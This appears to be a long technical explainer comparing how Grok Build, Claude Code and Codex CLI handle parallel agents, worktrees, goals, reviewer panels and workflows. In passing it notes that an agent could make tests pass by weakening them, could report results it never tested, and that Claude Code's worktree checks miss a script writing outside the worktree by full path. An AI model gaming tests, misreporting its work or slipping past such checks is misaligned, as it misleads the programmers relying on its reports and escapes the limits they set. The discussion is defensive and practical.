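The delivery agent changes `> 50` to `>= 50`. The receipt agent adds `${total(items):.2f}` to the receipt text, so an order of $60 now prints "$60.00". The cents agent removes `/ 100` from `total` and searches for code that calls it. In its worktree, only delivery.py calls `total`, so the agent changes `> 50` to `> 5000` there. Each agent also adds a test for its change, and all tests pass in all three worktrees.

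The programmer then saves each result on a branch. For the third agent, the commands are:

```bash
cd ~/.grok/worktrees/shop/cents
git switch -c cents
git add --all
git commit -m "Return totals in cents"
```

After doing the same for the other two, the programmer returns to the main folder and merges the branches. These commands are for linked worktrees. With standalone ones, the programmer would have to fetch each branch before merging it.

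```bash
cd ~/shop
git merge delivery
git merge --no-edit receipt
pytest
git merge cents
```

The first two merges are clean because the delivery and receipt agents changed different files, and the tests pass. The third merge stops with a conflict in delivery.py, where git shows both versions of the line:

```text
<<<<<<< HEAD
    return total(items) >= 50
=======
    return total(items) > 5000
>>>>>>> cents
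```

Neither version is right. With the first, any order of 50 cents or more would ship free. The second brings back the original bug. The programmer has to combine them into `>= 5000`, commit the result and run the tests again.

This time the receipt test fails, because the $60 order prints "$6000.00". Git reported no conflict in receipt.py, since only the receipt agent had changed that file. The cents agent had updated every caller it could find, but this one existed only in another agent's worktree. Here are the results for each pair of branches on its own:

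| Branches | Merge | Tests afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| delivery and receipt | Clean | Pass |
| delivery and cents | Conflict in delivery.py | Pass once the line reads `>= 5000` |
| receipt and cents | Clean | Fail, because the receipt shows $6000.00 |

The conflict is the less dangerous problem because git won't complete the merge until someone resolves it. The wrong receipt would have reached customers if nobody had written a test for it.

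The lecture slides in UT Austin's *Parallel subagents* contain a rule that predicts both problems. For each task, one lists the files it reads and the files it writes. Two tasks are independent only if neither writes a file that the other reads or writes:

A.writes ∩ (B.reads ∪ B.writes) = ∅ and B.writes ∩ (A.reads ∪ A.writes) = ∅

The delivery and receipt agents both read pricing.py, but neither writes it, so that pair passes. The delivery and cents agents both write delivery.py, so that pair fails. The receipt and cents agents write different files, and git merges their work without a conflict, but that pair also fails because the receipt agent's code depends on pricing.py, which the cents agent changes.

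The rule is harder to apply before the work starts, since nobody yet knows every file an agent will need. It can also miss tasks that depend on the same assumption without reading each other's files. For example, one agent might store prices in a database in cents while another writes a report that reads them as dollars. As UT Austin puts it, "Isolation does not fix task coupling".

For the shop, the simplest solution is to finish and merge the cents task first, then start the other two agents from the updated code. If all three have already finished, the programmer can run `git merge main` in the cents worktree and resolve the problems there, so the main branch never contains the broken receipt. UT Austin recommends rerunning the whole system's tests after merging each batch of work. Running them after every merge takes longer, but it shows which branch caused a failure.

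Separate folders don't help much when all the agents face the same obstacle. UT Austin describes an experiment in which Anthropic had 16 agents build a compiler. When they tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug and produced overlapping fixes. The extra agents became useful only after the researchers changed the test setup so that different agents saw different failures.

### What remains shared or missing

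Worktrees keep each agent's project files separate, but a running program also depends on things outside those files. Some are shared across the whole computer, and others are missing from a new worktree.

A new worktree usually lacks the project's installed dependencies. Most JavaScript projects keep these in a folder called node_modules, which they tell git to ignore. They usually ignore .env files too, which often hold a database address. According to the changelog, new worktrees keep a file that matches the project's ignore list if git tracks it. Since version 1.0.64, they have also left out files that only the user's personal ignore lists exclude. Ignored files that git doesn't track therefore seem to be left out, and an agent's first test run may fail because libraries are missing.

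The usual remedy is to install the dependencies again in each worktree. Users can instruct agents in AGENTS.md to run `npm install` before testing. A session-start hook could do the same, but Grok Build has run these hooks in the background since version 1.0.18, so the agent may begin before the installation finishes. Users can copy a .env file by hand. Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* describes the `.worktreeinclude` file that Claude Code has for such cases.

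Copying `.env` can cause another problem, because every worktree then uses the same database. If the cents agent converts the shop's test orders from dollars to cents, the delivery agent's code will read those numbers as dollars, and its tests will fail or, worse, pass for the wrong reason. Giving each worktree its own test database solves this. If the database is local, you may only need to change its name in each copy of `.env`, for example to `shop_cents` and `shop_delivery`.

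Agents can also conflict over ports, the numbers a computer uses to direct network connections to the right program. If two agents start the shop on port 3000, the second server normally fails to start. The second agent might then open port 3000 to check its work and see the first agent's version of the shop, so it could report that its own change works, or that it doesn't, without having tested it. Many servers have a setting for using a different port, such as `PORT=3001 npm start`.

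Tools such as Grove, a terminal program for managing worktrees, can do some of this work by assigning ports so that two copies of an application can run at the same time. Each worktree also has its own dependencies, build output and set of Docker containers. A container is an isolated environment with its own installed software and, usually, its own network ports. In Anthropic's compiler experiment, each agent worked in a container with its own clone of the repository rather than a worktree.

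Containers take more effort to set up, and they don't separate everything either. If all the agents use the same test account with a payment company, they still see each other's payments. Caches outside the project folder can cause similar confusion when a tool assumes only one copy of the project exists. A plain worktree is enough for the delivery fix, which needs only a few source files and a quick test, but containers are probably worth the effort when several agents each run the whole shop with its database.

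### Disk use and abandoned worktrees

Linked worktrees save space because they share the history, but each still needs its own files and dependencies. For example, if a project has 3 GB of history, 0.2 GB of files and 0.8 GB of dependencies, three linked worktrees would add 3 × (0.2 + 0.8) = 3 GB. Three separate clones with full history would add 3 × (3 + 0.2 + 0.8) = 12 GB. The command `grok du`, added in version 1.0.1, shows how much space the .grok folder uses, including its worktrees.

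Old worktrees are easy to forget, especially in a hidden folder. In *Antigravity Worktree Feature Issues*, a user of Google's coding agent Antigravity complains that its worktree feature creates folders in places that aren't obvious and doesn't clean them up. The user, who works alone, worries about being "a fat finger away from screwing up all my repos".

In July, ending or deleting a Grok Build session did not remove its worktree, so users had to do all the cleanup themselves. According to xAI's documentation from that month, `grok worktree list` shows existing worktrees and `grok worktree show <id>` gives the details of one. `grok worktree rm <id>` deletes a worktree, and adding `--dry-run` shows what it would delete. `grok worktree gc` clears entries whose folders no longer exist, and with `--max-age 7d` it also removes worktrees that have been idle for a week.

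That documentation is now out of date on how worktrees are removed. Since version 1.0.5, which Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 9fabadea800f* (2026) dates to 16 August, Grok Build has also removed worktrees automatically when its safeguards allow it. xAI says these safeguards prevent it from ever deleting the last copy of someone's work.

The checks behind this appeared in the source code a day earlier. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 5163763e703c* (2026) reports that `gc` keeps a worktree if it contains uncommitted changes, untracked or ignored files, or commits that exist nowhere else. The `--force` option doesn't skip these checks. Each run lasts about a minute and then reports how many worktrees it hasn't reached, so a user with a large backlog may have to run it several times.

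Grok Build can save references to otherwise unreachable commits under `refs/grok/reclaimed/`. Running `git for-each-ref refs/grok/reclaimed` in the repository lists them, and the user can create a branch from any of them. Later runs of `gc` clear out old references, so they aren't a permanent backup.

If the rule about ignored files covers node_modules, any worktree in which an agent has installed dependencies would fail the check. The automatic clean-up would then leave these worktrees in place, even though they are usually the largest. The user would have to find them with `grok du` and delete them with `grok worktree rm`.

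Before version 1.0.50, `grok worktree rm` could delete a worktree with unsaved changes even without the `-f` option, which forces deletion. It could also delete a folder that merely had the same name as a worktree the user had already removed. Version 1.0.52 stopped both `rm` and `gc` from deleting a worktree that an open session was using. It also stopped `rm` from deleting any folder that Grok Build hadn't created. Anyone with an older version should update before cleaning up, or at least run `git status` in each worktree first.

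## How does Grok Build run jobs too long for one conversation?

A job outgrows one conversation when its files, command output and replies no longer fit in the model's context window. Grok Build's basic remedy is compaction, in which the model summarizes the conversation so far and the summary replaces the older messages. This happens automatically as the window fills up, or when the user types `/compact`. The summary can leave out details that matter later, such as a programmer's instruction from two hours ago that old logins must keep working for seven days. The agent could still find that instruction in the saved transcript, but only if something prompted it to look.

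xAI's changelog records several repairs to compaction. Since version 0.2.52, Grok Build has rejected summaries so short that they would discard important information, and since 0.2.80 the agent's to-do list has survived compaction.

For longer jobs, Grok Build also has goals and workflows. A goal keeps one agent working in rounds until a panel of reviewers accepts the result. A workflow divides the job among many subagents. The documentation for both predates the November harness change.

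### How a goal runs and stops

The user types `/goal` followed by an objective. According to xAI's *Introducing /goal* (22 June 2026), the agent then plans an approach, turns it into a checklist and starts work. The user can send more instructions while it works. Unlike Plan Mode, `/goal` has no step where the user approves the plan.

After each round of work, Grok decides whether to continue, stop because it needs something from the user, or treat the goal as done. Originally, the agent had to make an explicit call to declare the goal complete. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 3af4d5d39897* (2026) reports that, since the source release of 21 July, the harness has started this check automatically after every round.

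When the goal looks done, several reviewer subagents check the work against the evidence. Grok marks the goal complete only if most of them agree, according to xAI's documentation of 9 November. Suppose the goal is to move the shop's login code to a new API, and the reviewers notice that the logout page still calls the old one. The agent fixes the page, and the reviewers check again.

A goal can also stop before it is complete:

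| Cause | What happens |
|---|---|
| The agent keeps getting stuck on the same gaps | The goal pauses and shows what is missing |
| Three rounds in a row contain no tool call | The goal pauses (since version 1.0.53) |
| The user types `/goal pause` or presses Ctrl+C | The goal pauses and can resume later |
| The user types `/goal clear` | Grok removes the goal |

Users can also cap the number of tokens a goal uses by adding, for example, `--budget 500000`. This is the most dependable limit, because an agent that keeps trying slightly different useless edits is still making tool calls and may not get stuck on the same gap, so the other limits may not stop it. But it's hard to choose a good number. The documentation doesn't explain whether text that the harness sends repeatedly counts each time, or what happens to a half-finished edit when the budget runs out.

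Since version 1.0.51, reopening a chat with an active goal also restarts work on that goal. Users who want to reread the chat later without restarting the work can pause the goal before leaving the chat.

### Why the finish line matters

xAI's documentation gives this as an example of a weak goal:

```text
/goal Migrate the auth module to the new API
```

xAI used the same example to introduce the feature in June. The reviewers have to decide for themselves what counts as a finished migration, which is a problem because one might accept the work once customers can log in through the new API, while another might expect the agent to have deleted all the old code.

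The strong version adds "verified by the auth test suite passing, without changing public endpoints". Endpoints are the addresses that other programs call, so keeping them unchanged protects programs such as the shop's mobile app from breaking. The reviewers can now run the tests and compare the endpoints before and after the change.

Even the strong version has gaps. The tests could pass while some of the code still uses the old API. In *Goal Engineering*, Greyling suggests a similar goal that also requires no remaining imports of the old login code, which a text search can confirm. The agent could also make the tests pass by weakening them. Version 1.0.5 added "honest-test expectations" to the instructions for goals, according to Tech Dev Notes, but it's safer to include "without editing the existing tests" in the goal as well.

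Greyling also recommends keeping the objective, the definition of "done" and a running log in a file called GOAL.md. Compaction doesn't affect a file in the repository, so the agent can reread the original wording after many rounds.

A user who sets a goal describes the result and lets the agent choose the method and change it between rounds, whereas in Plan Mode the user approves the method before work begins. Setting a goal works well when success is easy to recognize but the method is unknown, as when fixing a test that fails once in fifty runs. It works less well when the method matters. For example, a login migration could pass every test and still leave code that nobody on the team wants to maintain. In that case, it makes sense to agree on a plan first and then set a goal of carrying it out.

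The user's permission settings still apply during a goal. In ask mode, a goal left running overnight may stall until the user approves a command in the morning, so users have a reason to choose a looser mode for long jobs. Mistakes also become harder to undo. Since August, `/rewind` has removed messages from the conversation without restoring changed files, and Tech Dev Notes advises using git to restore them. The simplest precaution is to commit everything before starting a goal, or to run the goal in a separate worktree.

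### What agreement among the reviewers shows

Greyling argues that an agent is a poor judge of code it has just written. Reviewer subagents partly solve this because they start without the conversation in which the agent justified its solution. But if they run on the same model as the agent, they may all miss the same errors, such as a kind of security hole that the model tends to overlook.

In an invented example, each reviewer wrongly accepts unfinished work 20% of the time. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, a majority vote makes this mistake much less often. The table compares this with a case where 10% of unfinished jobs have a flaw that no reviewer can see, and only the remaining mistakes are independent.

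| Number of reviewers | Wrong acceptances, independent mistakes | Wrong acceptances, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 13% |
| 5 | 6% | 11% |

Adding more reviewers brings the middle column close to zero, but the last column never falls below 10%, so a unanimous panel is weaker evidence than it looks. A test that fails when the security hole is present would help more than two extra reviewers.

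Repeated reviews also give unfinished work more chances to pass. With three independent reviewers, work that stays unfinished through five reviews has about a 42% chance of passing at least once. Reviewers that have a record of the earlier gaps should do better. According to Tech Dev Notes, version 1.0.5 added instructions for resuming a reviewer and checking what had changed since the last attempt, as well as separate review instructions for analysis, code changes and research.

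Using different models could reduce the shared blind spots. According to xAI's changelog, versions since 0.2.61 let users choose models for the different roles in a goal through the `[goal]` section of the settings file. The changelog doesn't list the roles or their default models, so it is unclear whether the reviewers normally use the same model as the agent.

xAI has not reported a test of the panel in its launch post, documentation or changelog, and the documentation doesn't even give the number of reviewers. A useful test would give the panel a mix of finished jobs and jobs with known faults, count how many faulty ones it accepted, and compare that with a single reviewer and with the project's tests alone. Until someone publishes such figures, it is better to treat "complete" as a sign that the work is ready for a person to check.

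### Workflows

A workflow suits a job that splits into many independent pieces and ends in one report. xAI's *Workflows in Grok Build* (23 July 2026) gives the examples of sorting the last 100 reported issues and checking a whole codebase for one type of bug. Grok writes a script that sets out the phases, the subagents in each phase and how to combine their results. The script runs in the background, so the user can keep working in the same session.

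In xAI's documented example, the user wants to find bugs in a branch and have each finding checked:

```text
/create-workflow Review the current branch for bugs, then verify each finding
```

Grok first asks how widely to divide the work, how to verify the results and what to include. It then writes the script, tests it briefly to catch obvious faults, and saves it as a `.rhai` file. Rhai is a small scripting language for use inside Rust programs. Scripts in the project's `.grok/workflows/` folder are available to the whole team, while those in `~/.grok/workflows/` are available to one user in every project.

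The user starts the saved workflow with a command such as this:

```text
/workflow review-changes {"target":"origin/main...HEAD"}
```

The target is everything that has changed on the current branch since it split from the team's main branch. xAI doesn't show the finished script, but a plausible version would have a phase of reviewers followed by a phase of skeptics, subagents that try to disprove the reviewers' findings.

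Suppose eight reviewers each take one part of the shop's code, and together they report 24 possible bugs, of which 10 are real. A different skeptic then checks each report. If the skeptics keep 9 of the 10 real bugs and 3 of the 14 false alarms, the programmer has 12 reports to read instead of 24, and three quarters of them are real instead of fewer than half. But the skeptics have thrown out a real bug, and they can't add any that the reviewers missed, so the branch may still have bugs even when no reports are left.

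More skeptics would make each decision more reliable but would require more subagents. With five per finding, this review would need 8 + 24 × 5 = 128 subagents, which xAI confirms is the entire default budget for a run.

A script also enforces the order of work better than an approved plan does. After the user approves a plan, the model can still skip a step. In a workflow, the verification phase is part of the program, so it should run even if no model initiates it. The subagents within each phase can still do their work badly.

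These commands control a run:

```text
/workflow pause review-changes
/workflow resume review-changes
/workflow stop review-changes
```

xAI says that Grok Build saves progress during the run, so resuming never repeats finished work. If the programmer pauses the review after 20 of the 24 checks, only four should remain. Since version 0.2.112, users have also been able to resume runs that failed. Before version 1.0.53, the pause and stop commands could match a run's name too loosely and pick the wrong run, according to xAI's changelog. That version also added a warning when quitting Grok Build would stop a running workflow.

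Each saved workflow becomes a command. For example, a team that has saved a review workflow as "pr-review" can type `/pr-review 5137` to review pull request 5137 (a proposed set of changes). xAI says that Grok improves workflows between runs. Teams should review changes to a workflow's script as they would any other code, because a change meant to improve it might remove a check. The built-in `/deep-research` workflow sends questions to several subagents, checks their claims against the sources and returns a report with citations.

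Users can watch a run phase by phase, but xAI's documentation and the changelog differ on which command shows it. According to the documentation, `/workflows` shows live runs. According to the changelog, that command has opened a list of installed workflows since version 1.0.7, and `/workflow runs` shows the live runs. Since version 1.0.8, the number beside each subagent has shown how much context it is currently using, so adding these numbers up doesn't give the total tokens the run has used.

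Since version 1.0.9, the main agent has been able to launch saved workflows by itself, but subagents can't. As eWeek points out, a careless permission rule does more damage when many agents work in parallel. Users can turn workflows off by setting `GROK_WORKFLOWS=0`.

### Background tasks and repeated prompts

Many long jobs are just a long-running command, such as a build or a test server, which Grok Build can run in the background while the conversation continues. xAI's *Background Tasks* (2026, last updated on 21 July) says that the agent often does this by itself, and that the user can press Ctrl+B to move a running command to the background. Ctrl+G opens a list of everything running.

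The `/loop` command repeats a prompt at a set interval:

```text
/loop 5m Run the shop's tests and list the ones that fail
```

The first check starts immediately. The shortest interval is one minute, a loop expires after seven days, and up to 50 scheduled tasks can be active at once. If nobody stops it, a five-minute loop can run about 2,000 times in a week, using the model each time, so it helps to include a stop condition in the prompt, such as "stop when all tests pass". In July each repetition added a turn to the conversation, but since version 1.0.19 loops have always run in the background.

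The agent can attach a monitor to a script to watch for events that can happen at any moment. Each line the script prints becomes a notification in the conversation. A script that prints only the errors from a log is useful, but printing the whole log would interrupt the agent constantly and fill its context window.

Background tasks still depend on Grok Build staying open. As of version 1.0.52, shell commands stop when the user quits. When the user resumes a session, Grok Build tells the model which loops, subagents and workflows were still running, according to xAI's changelog.

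### The Agent Dashboard

The Agent Dashboard, opened with `/dashboard`, shows several sessions on one screen, so a programmer with three agents in three worktrees doesn't have to switch between terminal windows. Basenor's *Grok Agent Dashboard* (2026) dates it to 15 June. Each row shows a session's name, branch, permission mode, current activity and time since its last update. Since version 1.0.0, each row has also included a short summary of the agent's previous turn.

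Users can start new agents from the dashboard, and Ctrl+W gives each one a fresh worktree. A small panel lets them read an agent's latest messages, reply to it and answer its permission requests without opening the full session. This saves time, but users see less of the conversation when they approve a command. Before version 1.0.51, pressing a number key in this panel after moving up or down the list could answer a different agent's permission request than the one the user intended.

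## How do Claude Code and Codex CLI handle planning, subagents and worktrees?

When xAI released Grok Build on 14 May 2026, its two main rivals already had most of its headline features. Anthropic's Claude Code had a plan mode, subagents and worktrees. OpenAI's Codex CLI had a plan mode and subagents, while worktrees were available only in Codex's desktop app. This is how the three terminal tools compared that month:

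| | Grok Build | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Script piped to bash | Script or package manager | Script or npm |
| Planning | Plan Mode | Plan mode | Plan mode |
| Subagent types | xAI listed them in July | Built-in and custom | `default`, `worker`, `explorer` and custom |
| Subagents at once | No published limit | Not confirmed | 6 by default |
| Levels of subagents | No published limit | Not confirmed | 1 by default |
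| Worktrees | Yes, including for subagents | Yes, including for subagents | By hand only |
| Source code | Closed until 15 July | Closed | Apache 2.0 |

Codex's two limits come from OpenAI's documentation of 26 May. The tools are installed in much the same way. Codex has had an install script for macOS and Linux since 26 February, according to changelogs-info's *Codex CLI* (2026), so its users also have to decide whether to trust a script from the maker's server.

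### What each tool blocks during planning

In Claude Code, plan mode is one of several permission modes. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes the main conversation as read-only in this mode. Claude delegates the research to a subagent called Plan, and the harness denies this subagent the tools for writing and editing files.

When Ronacher examined Claude Code in 2025, its plan mode relied mostly on the prompt to keep the main conversation read-only. Anthropic may have tightened this since. If it hasn't, a model that ignored its instructions could still try to edit a file, whereas Grok Build's harness would reject the attempt. A user can reject Claude's plan and explain why, and Claude then revises it and asks for approval again.

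Codex users start planning with `/plan` and can add the task on the same line, as in `/plan refactor the auth module` (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Slash Commands Complete Reference*). Plan is one of Codex's "collaboration modes". *Codex CLI Guide 2026* (Crosley, 2026) mentions prompts written for these modes, so the rule against editing in Plan mode is probably at least partly an instruction to the model.

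Codex users can block changes more firmly with the sandbox. Since version 0.164.0 (23 October), typing `/permissions :read-only` during a session switches to a read-only permission profile. The operating system then enforces the limit on shell commands too, which Grok Build's Plan Mode doesn't do. A programmer planning the login migration could turn this profile on first and return to the normal one before the agent starts editing. But this is a separate step that someone who only types `/plan` may not think of.

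When the plan is ready, Codex asks whether to implement it. The user can instead stay in Plan mode and ask for changes. One option, "Yes, clear context and implement", starts a new session with the approved plan but without the conversation that led to it. This frees most of the context window but, as with compaction, risks losing instructions that the plan leaves out.

Codex version 0.169.0, released on 13 November, fixed the handover of plans, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Codex now passes on the full plan and keeps the old session open if the handover fails. Users of earlier versions may have started work from an incomplete plan.

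Codex also has an `update_plan` tool, which is easy to confuse with Plan mode. The model uses it to keep a checklist while working, without waiting for approval. Crosley notes that the tool has been off by default since version 0.152.0 (1 September).

### Claude Code's subagents and agent teams

Claude Code's three main built-in subagent types, Explore, Plan and general-purpose, closely resemble Grok Build's. Claude decides when to use a subagent by comparing the task with each type's description. When it starts an Explore subagent, it sets how thorough the search should be, from "quick" to "very thorough".

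Explore and Plan skip the project's CLAUDE.md files, which hold standing instructions for Claude, to keep research fast and cheap. This can cause mistakes. Suppose the shop stores prices in cents, as noted in CLAUDE.md. An explorer that hasn't read the file could find 5000 in the delivery code and report that free delivery starts at $5,000. The parent has read the file and might catch the error, but only if the summary includes the number.

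Exploration can also cost more than it used to. Before version 2.1.198, Explore always ran on Haiku, Anthropic's small and cheap model. It now uses the same model as the main conversation, up to Opus for users who connect directly to Anthropic's service. Users can switch back to Haiku by replacing the built-in subagent with their own, named `Explore` and containing the line `model: haiku`.

A custom type is a text file with a few settings at the top and instructions below. This one would look for mistakes like those in the shop's order totals:

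```markdown
---
name: price-checker
description: Checks that prices and totals use the same unit
tools: Read, Grep, Glob
---

Find every place where the code mixes cents and dollars.
List the file and line, and do not suggest changes.
```

The `tools` line lets the price checker read and search files but not edit them or run commands. Without that line, the subagent gets all the tools it can inherit. Other settings choose a model, limit the number of turns or set a permission mode.

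Users can store these files for one project or for all their projects, and an organization can install its own. If several have the same name, the organization's version takes priority, then any passed in when starting the session, then the project's, then the user's, then those from plugins. A subagent in a downloaded repository can therefore replace one the user wrote with the same name. Claude Code restricts plugins more tightly, ignoring any hooks, MCP servers or permission mode that their subagents specify.

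By version 2.1.205, Claude Code's subagents could start subagents of their own. Anthropic's documentation for that version describes an option that adds text to every subagent's instructions, "including nested subagents".

A subagent belongs to a single session. When agents need to share findings, Claude Code has agent teams, which are separate sessions that communicate with each other. A team can reuse the price checker's file. Claude Code adds the text below the file's settings to a team member's normal session instructions, whereas a subagent's instructions consist only of that text and basic details such as the working folder.

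Teams could have helped with the receipt bug described earlier, because the cents agent could have told the receipt agent about its change before either had finished. But the cents agent would still have had to recognize that the change was worth mentioning. By September, Claude could also pass findings between ordinary sessions in different worktrees, according to Anthropic.

### Codex's subagents and their limits

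Codex calls each subagent's session a thread. In May, `agents.max_threads` limited open threads to six by default, and `agents.max_depth` limited nesting to one level. The main session counted as level 0, so it could start subagents, but they couldn't start their own. Both defaults were unchanged on 17 June, when OpenAI still advised users to keep the depth at one unless they specifically needed more. It warned that, with deeper nesting, a broad instruction to delegate could make agents repeatedly start more agents. The thread limit wouldn't fully prevent this because it applies only to threads open at the same time, so a job could close six threads and open six more.

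By September, OpenAI's Chinese-language documentation had replaced `max_threads` with `agents.max_concurrent_threads_per_session`, although the old name still works. The limit no longer has a published default, and Codex picks a number if the user doesn't set one. Two sample files on the same page set it to eight and six. The page no longer lists a depth setting.

The one-level limit on nesting has probably gone too. CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, reproduces the text that Codex's newer multi-agent system gives the model. According to that text, a subagent can start its own subagents and message other running agents. Each agent has a name like a file path, such as `/root/task1/task_3`, which shows its place in the tree. The text is a repost, but it is consistent with the missing setting and with Crosley's notes on version 0.172.0, of 24 November, which mention links that open nested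 agents.

Anyone who relied on the old default of six should therefore set the number explicitly:

```toml
[agents]
max_concurrent_threads_per_session = 6
```

Adding `enabled = false` in the same place turns subagents off. Since version 0.168.0, this has replaced an older switch called `multi_agent`.

OpenAI has also loosened the rules for when Codex delegates. In May, Codex started subagents only if the user explicitly asked. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*, describes a "proactive" mode, added in June, in which Codex could also delegate without being asked. In the stricter mode, the user still had to ask, even if a project's AGENTS.md told Codex to delegate. But by September, OpenAI's documentation listed AGENTS.md and skills among the things that can trigger delegation. A stranger's repository can now make Codex start subagents, which use up the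 user's allowance faster than a single agent would.

Codex's built-in types are `default`, `worker` for making changes and `explorer` for reading code. A custom type is a TOML file, the same format as Codex's main settings. The price checker would look like this:

```toml
name = "price_checker"
description = "Checks that prices and totals use the same unit"
developer_instructions = """
Find every place where the code mixes cents and dollars.
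List the file and line, and do not suggest changes.
"""
sandbox_mode = "read-only"
```

The Claude Code version restricts the checker by leaving out tools, while the Codex version uses the sandbox. The sandboxed checker can still run a command such as `git log` to find out when a line changed, because the operating system blocks writing but not the command itself. The Claude Code checker has no shell, so it can only read the files as they are now. Adding a shell would make it more useful but would require permission rules to keep it from changing anything.

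When Codex starts a subagent, it reapplies any permission choices the user has made during the parent's session, even if the subagent's file sets something different. The price checker may therefore not stay read-only if the programmer started Codex with `--yolo`, which removes the sandbox and permission requests. Releasebot also lists a fix in version 0.170.0, released on 18 November, for a bug that could make subagents lose their sandbox restrictions.

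If a subagent needs permission while the user is looking at something else, Codex shows the request with the name of the thread it came from. The user can press "o" to open that thread and read what led to the request before answering. In a script, where nobody can answer, the action fails and the parent receives the error.

Custom agent files can also go out of date. OpenAI's September examples still assign two subagents to GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a model OpenAI retired on 14 September, according to Crosley. Anyone who copied the examples unchanged would have to choose another model.

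For large batches, the May documentation described an experimental tool that reads a CSV file and starts one worker per row. A shop could list 200 product pages in the file and have Codex check each one. Each worker had 30 minutes by default and had to report exactly once, and Codex marked the row as an error if it didn't. This is simpler than a Grok Build workflow with several phases, but many large jobs repeat the same small task, and a list of rows is easier to write and check than a script for those jobs.

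### Worktrees in Claude Code

The command `claude --worktree delivery` creates a folder at `.claude/worktrees/delivery/` inside the project and opens a session there. It also creates a branch called `worktree-delivery` for the agent's commits, whereas in Grok Build the commits belong to no branch until someone creates one.

Claude Code and Grok Build also start worktrees from different code. By default, Claude Code uses the main branch on the team's shared server, fetching a new copy if the last one is more than a day old. If the programmer has committed the change from dollars to cents but hasn't pushed it, an agent in a new Claude Code worktree wouldn't have that change and would write the delivery limit as 50 instead of 5000. Grok Build would include the change, along with any half-finished edits.

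Claude Code users can set `worktree.baseRef` to `"head"` to start a worktree from their own latest commit. Uncommitted edits are not carried over with either setting, because git creates the worktree from a commit. Claude Code's default is better for independent tasks, while Grok Build's is better for continuing work the user has already begun. Claude Code users can also start from a colleague's pull request with a command such as `claude --worktree "#1234"`.

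The biggest difference is what happens when an agent tries to leave its worktree. Anthropic's September documentation describes four checks, which also apply to any subagents the session starts. If the main checkout is in `~/shop`, they would block these actions:

| Check | Example of a blocked action |
|---|---|
| File edits | Using the edit tool on `~/shop/pricing.py` |
| Working directory | Running a command from inside `~/shop` |
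| Git redirects | `git -C ~/shop reset --hard` |
| Command shape | A command too obscure for Claude Code to tell where its git operations would take effect |

The third example would discard the programmer's uncommitted work in the main folder. When Claude Code blocks such a call, it gives the model the reason and a way to proceed. For the fourth check, which users can't turn off, the model usually has to split a complicated command into several plain ones. The check will sometimes block harmless commands, but this only adds a step for the agent.

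These checks aren't a sandbox, and they don't seem to cover a Python script that runs inside the worktree and writes to `~/shop/pricing.py` by its full path, unless git is involved. Only the second check applies to commands in Windows PowerShell. Claude Code has also had a bug much like Grok Build's, in which commands ran in the wrong folder. Before version 2.1.203, if a worktree disappeared while its subagent was working, the subagent's next command could run in the main checkout.

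Users can give subagents separate worktrees by asking in the prompt or by adding `isolation: worktree` to a custom type. The setting is more dependable because it applies every time, without relying on the user remembering or the model choosing well. It would make sense for a type that renames functions across many files but be pointless for the price checker, which never edits.

Claude Code copies ignored files such as `.env` into a new worktree if the user lists them in `.worktreeinclude`, a file in the project's main folder that uses the same patterns as `.gitignore`. It copies only files that git ignores, so a badly written pattern can't overwrite the project's code with a different version. Copying `.env` gives every agent the same database address, which causes the problems described earlier. Dependencies are still missing, and Anthropic suggests asking Claude to install them.

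Clean-up depends on how the session ends and what is in the folder:

| Situation | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| The user quits an unnamed session with no changes | Deletes the worktree and its branch |
| The user quits a named session with no changes | Asks first |
| The user quits a session with changes or new commits | Asks whether to keep or delete everything |
| A subagent finishes without changes | Deletes its worktree |
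| A subagent finishes with changes | Keeps its worktree |
| A script finishes | Leaves the worktree in place |

A periodic sweep later removes old worktrees from subagents and background sessions, but keeps any with changed files, untracked files or unpushed commits. These exceptions don't include ignored files. If ignored files don't protect a worktree, Claude Code can remove worktrees in which an agent has only installed dependencies, while Grok Build's safeguards would keep them. But the sweep could then also delete an agent's changes to an ignored settings file. Before version 2.1.246, the sweep could delete a worktree the user had made by hand if an old session record pointed to it.

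In both Claude Code and Grok Build, answering "don't ask again" in the main checkout also affects worktrees. In Claude Code, permanently approving a shell command in a worktree also approves it in the main checkout, and the approval remains after the worktree is deleted. This may surprise some users, since it's easy to be less careful in a temporary folder.

Teams that don't use git can isolate their agents in Claude Code by writing scripts that create and remove the working folders. Anthropic gives an example for Subversion, an older version control program. Grok Build's worktrees require git.

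### Worktrees in the Codex app and terminal tool

OpenAI launched the Codex app on 2 February 2026, according to Verdent's *Codex App*. OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* (2026) presents it as a way to manage several agents at once. In May, OpenAI's *Codex app features* explained that the user chooses either Local, which works directly in the project folder, or Worktree for each new thread. In projects that use git, automatic background jobs always get their own worktrees.

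The app's "Handoff" feature moves a conversation and its unfinished changes between the main folder and a worktree, so a programmer can let an agent work in a worktree and then try out the result in the main folder. Vaughan (2026) warns in *Codex CLI Worktree Lifecycle* that files ignored by Git don't move with it. To prepare a new worktree, the app can run a setup script that installs dependencies and copies `.env`. A script can do more than Claude Code's list of files, since it could also give each worktree its own database name. In June, the app kept 15 worktrees by default and could delete older ones automatically.

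Codex's terminal tool had none of this in April. Vaughan's article, dated 11 April, describes users creating worktrees with git and starting Codex inside them. The change came quickly in September:

| Date | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September | | OpenAI adds the code for creating worktrees |
| 9 September | 0.154.0 | `--worktree` and `/worktree` arrive as an experiment |
| 17 September | 0.155.0 | Users can hide, archive and delete worktree sessions |
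| 22 September | 0.156.0 | The feature is on by default |
| 23 October | 0.164.0 | Users can no longer turn it off with a feature switch |

The first date comes from Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI, 2 September 2026*, and the rest from Crosley. Scripts could use the feature from the first experimental version. Since version 0.155.0, Codex has asked for confirmation before deleting any worktree, even one without changes, which is more cautious than Claude Code. Since October, the agent has also had tools for creating and listing worktrees in projects the user trusts.

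### Which tool had each feature first

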